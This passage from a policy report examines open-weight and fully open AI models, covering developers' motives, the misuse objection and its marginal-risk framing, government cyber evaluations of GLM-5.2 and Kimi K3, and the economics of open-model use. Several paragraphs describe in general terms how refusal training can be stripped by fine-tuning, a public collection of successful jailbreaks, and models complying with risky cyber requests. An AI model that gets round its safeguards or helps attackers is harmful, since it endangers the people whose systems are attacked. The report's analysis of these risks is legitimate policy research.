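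Others have decided against Apertus so far. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, runs a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model* reports a 20-question test in which Apertus 1.0 gave 13 good answers, version 1.5 gave 15, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheap model, gave 18. The test is too small to make much of the two-answer improvement, but the gap to OpenAI's model fits the other evidence. Liip blamed some of the errors on the software that looks up information for the model. It told Ibrahim that it had not used Apertus in any client project.

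The developers learned little from this use until September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to Lumo, its AI assistant. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the researchers now get direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. Commercial developers have had such feedback for years, and Tan and colleagues consider it the most useful data for improving a model.

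### Why developers share

Linåker and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on motives. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. They started from a list of 250 popular models on Hugging Face, found no community projects on it, and added several they already knew. One researcher coded each interview by theme and another checked the coding.

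The sample includes Meta, the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, Ai2, the National Library of Norway and volunteer groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Every developer in the sample had released something openly, so the study can show why developers share but not how common each motive is. Respondents were also describing their own employers, and one of the four authors works for Hugging Face, which runs one of the projects and coordinated another.

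Publicly funded developers often said they had a duty to be open. An interviewee at the National Library of Norway said, "We are paid by the government, and so we should do that." A developer at Fraunhofer IAIS, the German research institute that led the OpenGPT-X project, made the same point about the 800,000 publicly funded GPU hours that went into its model Teuken-7B.

They also had practical reasons. AI Singapore, a public programme, tries to build models that are "70% complete", so that others can finish them for their own purposes without repeating the expensive part. The Fraunhofer developer argued that Europe has no AI companies on the American scale and needs many smaller organisations to build on one another's work. Several projects aimed to build models that handle languages commercial developers had neglected, such as Thai or Polish.

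Companies gain from open releases in other ways. Meta wants developers to build on Llama because their improvements and habits make it more valuable, as Mark Zuckerberg has said publicly. The Meta interviewee described getting the model onto devices from phones to augmented reality glasses. Smaller firms want people to notice them. A developer at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, pointed out that outsiders can't tell how good an unreleased model is. An open release can also attract staff, which mattered to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit institute that competes with industry for researchers.

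Nvidia and the cloud companies have a further incentive to release open models. Almost anyone who trains or runs a model needs chips, so Nvidia can profit from a model it gives away. Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers and can earn from hosting open models, including their competitors'.

### Why developers hold back

The same companies have good reasons to release only the weights. Interviewees told Linåker and colleagues that some developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. Good datasets take a lot of work to prepare, and their owners see them as an advantage over rivals. Developers readily use other people's open data but contribute less of their own.

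A company that sells access to its models has even more to lose by publishing the weights of its best one, because a hosting company can then offer the same model without having paid to train it. Releasing a weaker model and keeping the strongest one closed avoids most of that loss while still attracting developers.

Legal risk gives companies another reason to hide data. A full list of training sources would show copyright owners whose work the developer had used. The Apertus technical report mentions allegations that many open-weight models were trained on large amounts of illegal material. Even a developer that has done nothing wrong may hold data under a contract that forbids sharing it. Releasing only the weights makes a lawsuit harder to prepare, although it doesn't protect the developer if the sources become known another way.

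Other reasons are practical. A company may write its training software for its own computers and see little point in spending weeks making it work elsewhere. A team that wants outside help with pretraining also has to arrange it before the expensive run begins.

These incentives explain why so many commercial developers release weights but not training data. Weights are enough to win users. Publishing the data mostly helps competitors, researchers and lawyers, so a company that earns money from its model has little reason to do it. Nvidia has more reason to publish data because competitors who train their own models also buy its chips. If this reasoning is right, what a company sells should predict its openness better than whether it counts as commercial. The high score of Nvidia's Nemotron fits this prediction, but a single company is weak evidence.

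### Chinese developers

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba count as commercial developers here because they earn money from AI products or from services that use them. The Chinese government has more ways to steer them than Western governments have to steer their own companies, but that does not make them state-backed, which here means depending on public money or computers.

Their releases follow the usual commercial pattern. The Ant Group interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, releases its weights but withholds its training data and software. This was one reason his laboratory tried to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 model and publish what DeepSeek had withheld, and it did at least part of this work openly.

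Besides model weights, BAAI shares 11 datasets and a family of open software tools for building models, according to Linåker and colleagues. BAAI's interviewee said the institute relied on two open text collections, Common Crawl and the Pile, both from American nonprofits.

Political borders can limit openness in both directions. Meta requires people to apply before they download Llama, and the Ant Group interviewee could not do so because his identity showed he was in mainland China. Network firewalls also make it harder for Chinese and foreign developers to work together. For an engineer in Shanghai, a Chinese model with secret training data may therefore be more open in practice than an American one with a similar licence.

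### Does state backing make a model open?

Apertus and K2 show that state-backed developers can publish nearly everything. Other publicly supported projects have published less.

- **Teuken-7B.** Ten German organisations worked on OpenGPT-X under a public grant and released the model's weights. Linåker and colleagues list no datasets from the project.
- **BLOOM.** The French government subsidised the supercomputer time for this model, but its licence bans certain uses.
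- **Falcon.** A government research institute in Abu Dhabi made this model. Like BLOOM, it fell short in the Open Source Initiative's trial because of its legal terms. K2 comes from the same emirate and is among the most open models in the world.
- **SEA-LION.** AI Singapore built several versions of this model on Llama and Gemma, so it cannot publish the data behind the original weights. It used Apertus for another version, and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that full openness was one of the reasons.

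The National Library of Norway would like to release everything but publishes only what it is "allowed to release". A library can legally access many books that it may not distribute as training data. In this case, public ownership of the collection makes it easier to build a good model but harder to make that model fully open.

All these developers let people download their models. Public funding may usually lead to open weights, but these cases cannot show that it does, because Linåker and colleagues looked for projects on Hugging Face, where a ministry's private model would not appear.

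A state-backed project can also be open in its results but rather closed in how it works. AI Singapore requires a contract for most outside contributions because it belongs to a university that wants everything documented. BLOOM had more than 1,000 volunteers, but only Hugging Face staff dealt with the supercomputer's operators, and the company's chief scientist had the final say. One participant from another project found the committees slow and would not run research that way again.

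Full openness does not require state backing. Ai2 began with private donations, although a public grant now supports the successors to its Olmo models. Hugging Face is a company, and heise online groups its small SmolLM models with Olmo and Apertus.

The two sides also depend on each other, and a government that pays for a fully open model relies in part on what companies choose to publish. In the last main stage of pretraining for Apertus 1.5, two Nvidia datasets supplied about 22% of the text that was not paired with images or audio, and datasets that Hugging Face had prepared supplied another 46%. Much of this was ordinary web text that the companies had filtered, so the Swiss team could probably have replaced it with enough work. But the project would have cost more, or produced a worse model, if the companies had not published their data.

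## Reasons to release models openly, and the misuse objection

Companies that release models openly usually do so because it helps their business. Campaigners argue that open release also benefits the public. The Open Forum for AI, a group of universities, nonprofits and individual fellows led by Carnegie Mellon University, made this case in a September 2026 statement. It said that the United States needs more open models because they promote competition through local control and lower costs. According to the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), the forum wants more investment in open models and new partners from industry, academia and government.

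The statement covers open source and open-weight models together, but the arguments for release differ in how much openness they require. A company looking for a cheaper model needs only the weights, while a researcher who wants to know why a model is biased needs to see its training data.

### Research that others can check

Scientists trust a result more when other people can check it, and checking a result about a model requires access to the same model. The owner of a closed model can change or retire it between experiments, but a researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can repeat the test on the same model years later.

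Some research also requires looking inside the model. Interpretability research, for example, studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some of this work is impossible through an API. Three of the paper's eight authors work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

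Weights are enough for this kind of work, but they don't show how training produced the model. To check for contamination, for instance, a researcher needs the training data. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, make a similar point about bias, which a model can pick up from public internet text. Rerunning the training also requires the code and a great deal of compute. Few laboratories could repeat the 6 million GPU hours of the main Apertus run, so most could only repeat one stage or train a smaller version.

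A developer could instead share the weights only with selected researchers. Tse and colleagues think this keeps many of the benefits of openness. But the developer would then decide who may examine its model, which is a problem for research that might embarrass the developer.

### Rivals and lower prices

One argument for releasing models openly is that it increases competition. A few companies own the best models and can charge far more than it costs to run them. Once a model's weights are public, any hosting company can offer the same model, and customers can move to the cheapest host.

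The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared prices in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro $0.28. The comparison uses the developers' advertised prices, so it doesn't show how much competition between hosts lowers prices. Some of the difference must also come from the models' design.

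Releasing the weights is enough for this argument if the licence lets others sell access to the model. Hosts can then compete with each other, but if only a handful of developers can train a strong model, every host depends on those developers to keep releasing models. Publishing data and code would make it cheaper for new developers to enter, although they would still need chips. Trivedi and Meysenburg add that customers need open technical standards so that they can switch between models.

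### Access that nobody can withdraw

In mid-June 2026 the US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable about two weeks later. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to "trusted partners" at the government's request.

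A foreign company that had built its product on Fable 5 could only wait or switch. If it had built on an open-weight model running on its own machines, neither the developer nor a foreign government could have turned the model off. Retiring a model for ordinary business reasons can have the same effect as a ban.

Running a model locally can also make it faster and more reliable. Brookings, an American think tank, gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which has no time to wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

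Weights are clearly enough for this argument, but they don't make their holder fully independent. The holder still needs chips, and governments restrict chip exports too. A model also falls behind if its holder can't get newer versions. This matters less to an office that translates letters than to a company that sells programming tools.

### Small languages and special uses

Commercial developers put most of their effort into languages and tasks with many paying customers. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training a new one, so a university or small company can serve the people those developers neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, gives minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as examples.

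Someone adapting a model to a language may need only the weights, particularly if the model already handles that language fairly well. If it doesn't, they will want to know which texts in the language the model was trained on, and they can learn that only from the training data or a detailed description of it.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. And a strong closed model may handle Welsh better without adaptation than a weak open model does after months of work. The argument is therefore most convincing for users who can't send their data to another company, and for languages that closed models handle badly.

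### The misuse objection

A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back. This worries critics more than anything else about open release.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. Websites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on.

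Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can undo this by training the model further. With the largest models, that takes skill and a lot of compute, so few people can do it. But Tse and colleagues warn that one capable team could remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. The original developer might never find out.

Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also accidentally weaken its safeguards. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it.

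A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a reason to wait, because an open release can't be undone. But new models arrive every few weeks, so a delay of several months could remove much of the value of a release.

### Marginal risk

Criminals can already use closed models, search engines and older open models, so a new release doesn't cause all the harm they do with it. Marginal risk is the expected harm if the developer releases the model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't.

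Suppose fraudsters would steal $100 million next year with the tools they already have, and $102 million if a new model came out. The marginal risk is $2 million, even if they used the new model for half of the thefts, because most of those thefts would have happened anyway.

An open release adds less risk of misuse if closed models are already easy to misuse, so an estimate of the added risk has to account for failures of closed models' safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a public effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their developers' rules.

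Judging each release by its marginal risk can still let the total risk grow. If each of twenty releases raises the risk by 3% over what came before, each looks acceptable, but together they raise it by about 81% (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81). Both the *International AI Safety Report* and Tse and colleagues warn about this. A regulator could also measure the total increase by comparing each new model with the situation on a fixed date, but judging a single developer this way would be unfair because it would blame that developer for everyone else's releases.

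Open models may also prevent some harm. According to Brookings, Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 to work out how intruders had broken in. A full estimate would subtract such benefits from the added harm.

### What evaluations have found

In a 2024 report, the US Commerce Department concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, welcomed the conclusion. Open models have become much more capable since then, so the report is weak evidence about current ones.

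The following year, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes to find out how dangerous they could become. It reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. This kind of test is more useful than testing a model with its safeguards in place, because some people who get the weights will remove the safeguards.

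Most of the newer public evidence is about cybersecurity. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from its tests of GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model in this field. The four-month figure is from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure is from a simulated attack on a company network. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that its own tests showed the model to be similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2.

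AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Companies and governments with access to the best closed models can use those months to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They used a simulated network attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone has directed it to do so and given it network access.

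The simulation was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and nothing happened when the model set off an alert. But the test could also lead readers to underestimate the marginal risk, because the institutes turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker model that always complies than from a stronger one that usually refuses.

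These lags may already be out of date. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners and published the weights later. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a release for safety reasons before.

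Many experts worry more about biology, but there is less public evidence. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models now beat people with PhDs on some biology and chemistry questions and at solving problems in the laboratory. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. But causing serious harm also takes materials and practical skill, which these tests can't fully account for.

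These evaluations all measure what models can do or which requests they will comply with, not how much harm people have caused with open models that they couldn't have caused otherwise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a research agenda for making such models safer, says the amount of added harm is still unclear. The evidence shows that the means of misuse are spreading faster than in 2025, but nobody has a good estimate of the damage.

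### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter supporting open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the group. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. The letter also asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to compute and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.

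The companies argue for open models on grounds of competition and control, but accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They answer that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models aren't automatically safe, since people can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't see.

This answer works only if the marginal risk is low. A release mostly helps defenders if attackers already have an equally good model, but it gives attackers something new if closed models reliably refuse to help them. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 suggests that defenders can benefit before the weights are public. When Z.ai announced the model, it published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open source projects, according to eWeek.

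Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed the letter over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Two days before the letter, Axios had reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A company can support open weights in general and still worry about the strongest ones.

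Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and spoke well of proposals that would exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities.

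Amodei disagreed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He argued that in biology an attack might be quick to prepare while the defence takes years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. These tests can show what a model can do, but not whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it.

Both sides stand to gain financially, so their interests don't show which side is right. Nvidia and many other signatories earn money when people use open models. Companies with closed models benefit if regulators put more burdens on open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors.

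The two sides are closer than the argument in the press suggested. Both oppose a ban, and both want models to be tested. They differ mainly over timing. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Amodei has the better argument for the strongest models, because it's too late to withdraw the weights by the time anyone has demonstrated harm. Testing every small model the same way would add costs for little benefit, so his position depends on a sensible exemption for them.

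### Does the objection apply to publicly funded models?

Releasing fully open models such as Apertus and K2 has so far hardly increased the risk of misuse, because they are much weaker than the best open-weight models. Someone who wants to misuse a model can download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. This would still be true if governments banned new open-weight releases, because existing copies would remain in circulation.

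People who disagree about the strongest models mostly agree about weaker ones. Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that the benefits of release may outweigh the risks when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Amodei's view of university models is similar.

The misuse objection would start to apply if a public model could give serious help with an attack and did so better than any model people can already download. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, can already give serious help with cyberattacks, at least against weak defences. A public model of the same ability would therefore add little risk, but one clearly ahead of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would need the same testing as a commercial model.

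An overall score isn't enough to decide whether to release a model openly. A fairly small model trained for one branch of biology could be the best in the world at a dangerous task and still be a poor chatbot. A research council that funds such a model should have it tested for that task, however it ranks on a general index.

Public models also won't necessarily stay behind. Apertus already used about two-thirds of the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a government could afford a training run on that scale. Campaigners who want a public model to rival the best commercial ones can't also argue that it's safe because it's weak.

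A public team that trains its own model can remove dangerous material from the data before training, which a team that adapts a company's weights can't do. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Tse and colleagues note that filtering doesn't help if users can supply the missing information themselves. A fully open project would also have to decide how much to publish about what it removed, since a detailed list could guide people to the dangerous material.

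## Who benefits when a model is released

Advocates of open release predict that it will benefit companies that want cheaper models and offices that want to keep their data in-house, among others. Researchers have tested some of these predictions with surveys, usage records and download counts. Most of the evidence concerns software developers and the companies that serve them, with much less on public offices and speakers of small languages.

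### Developers

In May 2026 the market research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. Mozilla has a stake in the result because it campaigns for open source AI, and in its post introducing the findings it tells readers to be "owners, not renters". In the survey, a model counts as open if people can download its weights.

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of developers in its sample used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% only closed ones. These groups add up to 100%, so the sample leaves out anyone who doesn't use AI models, including people who tried them and gave up.

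Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in a working product or service, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Some of this gap may be harmless, because a developer who uses both kinds might experiment with several free models and then build the product on a closed one.

Among professional developers in SlashData's survey, the production rate for closed models rises from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at companies with more than 1,000. For open models, it rises only from 53% to 57%. Large companies have more money and specialists, so SlashData concludes that a shortage of either isn't the main obstacle and that open models lack good tools and hosting. But large companies can also negotiate support and legal guarantees with closed-model providers, which gives them less reason to run a model themselves. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

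Developers named computing cost most often as an obstacle (27%), but security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment (23%) were close behind. Mozilla also found that people who had stopped using open models named cost about as often as people who still used them, but were more likely to name operational problems. Cheaper compute might therefore do less to keep developers using open models than cost's place at the top of the list suggests.

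Mozilla has an obvious reason to publicise the 79% figure. The production gap is somewhat more convincing because it reflects less well on open models, though Mozilla also uses it to argue for more investment in open tools.

### What people run on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from software to hundreds of AI models, so a developer can switch models without signing up with each provider. It publishes the number of tokens each model handles. Most AI companies don't publish these figures, so economists rely heavily on OpenRouter's.

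In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter were open-weight, according to Mozilla. Chinese companies built seven of the eight. DeepSeek also overtook Google in text requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

Chinese models still led in usage on OpenRouter in November. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, and that six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of them.

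The shift happened quickly. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated how much of the traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
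| 20 July 2026 | 58 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four companies lost most of their share in six months, but their traffic grew almost fortyfold over the whole period. Open models gained mainly because they took most of the new traffic.

Spending is distributed differently. The largest category of spending on the platform is writing software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on the Chinese state news site China.org.cn. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, had already found a similar split, with closed models doing more of the valuable work and open models doing cheaper work in bulk.

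Token counts also overstate the popularity of wordy models. When Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3, the model produced about 130 million tokens, while the median for other models was about 63 million. If one model used twice as many tokens as another to do the same work for the same number of customers, it would appear twice as popular.

### Why OpenRouter isn't the whole market

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter's share of the inference market at just under 1%. Large customers often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company, and those purchases don't appear in OpenRouter's data. The data also leave out people who pay for a chatbot subscription or run a model on their own machine.

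OpenRouter's customers are also probably more willing than most to try a cheap new model, since they chose a service built for switching between models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because they found its selection of models and its user base too limited, and thought the figures favoured models that had no API elsewhere.

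OpenRouter's figures leave out local use, which makes open models look less popular than they are. They also leave out direct contracts and chatbots, which makes closed models look less popular than they are. The figures are good evidence that many price-conscious developers have moved to Chinese open-weight models, but not that most AI use has moved to them.

### The $25 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue calculated how much buyers could have saved in 2025 by using open models more. Nagle works at MIT and the Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects, and Yue is at Georgia Tech. They collected daily token counts and prices from OpenRouter between May and September 2025, then matched each model with its benchmark scores.

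The average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Competition between hosts explains part of the difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, for example, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Even so, they accounted for only about 20% of the tokens and about 4% of the revenue.

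For each week of the summer and each closed model, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher. If they found one, they calculated what customers would have saved by moving all their requests to it. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00. A customer who switched would have saved 91% on input tokens.

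Switching would have cut total spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how the economists picked each replacement model. The median was 70.6%. The economists then applied these percentages to three estimates of the worldwide market in 2025.

| Basis of the market estimate | Market in 2025 | Saving at 57.4% | Saving at 70.6% | Saving at 80.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
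| Survey by the investor Menlo Ventures | $35.1 billion | $20.1 billion | $24.8 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Google's token counts | $42.7 billion | $24.5 billion | $30.2 billion | $34.2 billion |
| OpenAI's estimated API revenue | $60.4 billion | $34.7 billion | $42.6 billion | $48.3 billion |

Nagle and Yue prefer an estimate of $24.8 billion. It depends on several strong assumptions, including that OpenRouter's customers spend much as other buyers do. Nagle and Yue think this assumption makes their estimate conservative, because other buyers are probably even less inclined to use open models.

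The estimate also assumes rapid growth. Menlo Ventures' survey put the market at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, so a $35.1 billion total implies that buyers spent $26.5 billion in the second half, three times as much. If spending had stayed level, the market would have been $17.2 billion and the saving about $12 billion.

The most doubtful assumption is that price and benchmark scores capture everything a buyer cares about. A model that scores well on science questions may still be worse at following a company's instructions, and rewriting software for a new model costs money. Nagle and Yue say they can't separate good reasons like these from habit or ignorance. They measured the price buyers paid for everything the benchmarks leave out, and some of that was probably worth paying for.

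Most of the $25 billion would be a transfer from closed AI companies to their customers rather than a gain for society as a whole. Some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model.

The same paper gives a much smaller estimate of what users of open models were already saving. If open models had disappeared and their users had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year. This estimate is the better measure of who benefited in 2025, but it leaves out the value of adapting open models and learning from them, which Nagle and Yue think could exceed the direct savings.

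Both figures are probably out of date, because OpenRouter's customers have since moved so far towards open models. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But open models aren't always the cheapest. Running all of Artificial Analysis' main tests in July 2026 cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $712 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $640 with Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI.

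### Customers of closed models

People who never use an open model may still benefit if its release forces companies that sell closed models to cut their prices. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can happen even when few customers switch. A buyer who could run a good open model at a known cost has a credible alternative, which sellers have to consider when they set prices.

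*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices, reports that closed competitors cut their prices after each major open release. It also finds that market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 on a standard scale where 10,000 means a monopoly. The market would still count as highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800.

Competition from open models probably lowers AI prices, but nobody has a reliable figure for the effect. Prices were already falling as chips and software improved, so a price cut after an open model's release might have happened anyway. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models stayed fairly level from May to September 2025, although Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came out during those months. Companies with closed models may have responded by releasing new, cheaper models instead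 of cutting the price of existing ones.

The developer of an open model can still raise its prices. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output-token prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Customers who object can use the same model through another host.

### Chip companies and rival developers

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and said that it had trained the model cheaply. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January.

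The worry proved wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. But closed models also need Nvidia's chips, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from open ones.

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its rival Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, fell 35% in two days, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%. Nvidia's shares fell less than 5%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open-weight models, barely moved. Taboga attributes the difference to the larger companies having other products and several ways to profit from AI, while Zhipu and MiniMax depend on selling access to models much like Kimi.

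Taboga does not claim that either release caused these falls. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and the war between the US and Iran was escalating again in July 2026. The second case is also limited as evidence about openness, because Moonshot had promised to publish the weights but hadn't yet done so. Investors were reacting to a strong new competitor before anyone could download its model.

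Moonshot gained attention and more customers than it could serve, and it paused new subscriptions within days. Once the weights are public, a cloud company with spare chips can take on customers the developer has to turn away. Taboga compares this with open source software in the 1990s and 2000s, when Amazon built a profitable business on free database software that it didn't own. If AI follows the same course, releasing models moves profits from the companies that train them to companies that own computers, sell support or already have the customers.

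### The llama.cpp case

People who run a model on their own laptop pay no cloud company, so local use might spread profits more widely. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) tests this idea with llama.cpp, free software for running models on ordinary computers. The software stores each weight less precisely, sometimes with only four bits, so that a 7-billion-parameter model fits in a normal computer's memory. Many desktop programs for local AI depend on it.

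The researchers examined all 7,681 changes the project's maintainers accepted from its start in March 2023 to March 2026. They sorted each change by the part of the software it affected and identified the contributor's employer where they could. They also read company announcements and developers' blogs to work out why firms took part.

Companies that release models do little of the work needed to make them run. Across 69 model families that each needed at least five changes, the median number made by the model's own developer was zero. Developers made 6.7% of all these changes, while the project's core team made 34.4% and people with no known employer made 30.2%. Model developers therefore reach a wider audience partly through other people's work, much of it probably unpaid.

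Chip companies have an interest in open models. Apple, Intel, Huawei, Qualcomm and AMD all have versions of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, for their chips. Some of these companies sell few chips to AI data centres, and local AI could bring them customers they couldn't win in the cloud.

The code for Nvidia's chips has received about 800 changes, nearly twice as many as the code for Apple's. Nvidia benefits from these changes, though outsiders wrote most of them. The largest individual contributor is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who works on the code in a personal capacity.

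By 2026, Nvidia's engineers made about half of the changes to the project's code for Vulkan, a standard that works with graphics chips from many manufacturers. One of their additions uses a feature found only on Nvidia's chips, so owners of other chips can still use Vulkan but don't benefit from that addition.

Hugging Face also gained influence in February 2026, when it hired the founder of llama.cpp and his core team. It already hosted most of the models that people download, and its engineers had helped write the tools that convert those models and load them into llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues argue that Hugging Face now influences nearly every step between a model's release and its use on someone's computer.

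The study is convincing about who does the work and who influences the project, but weaker on who makes money, because counting code changes doesn't measure profit. The software's licence lets people copy it and start a competing version, which limits how much Hugging Face or Nvidia could impose on users. The more realistic danger is that volunteers gradually leave and nobody else can afford to maintain the software. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the project's first months but only about 30% by 2026.

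### Public offices

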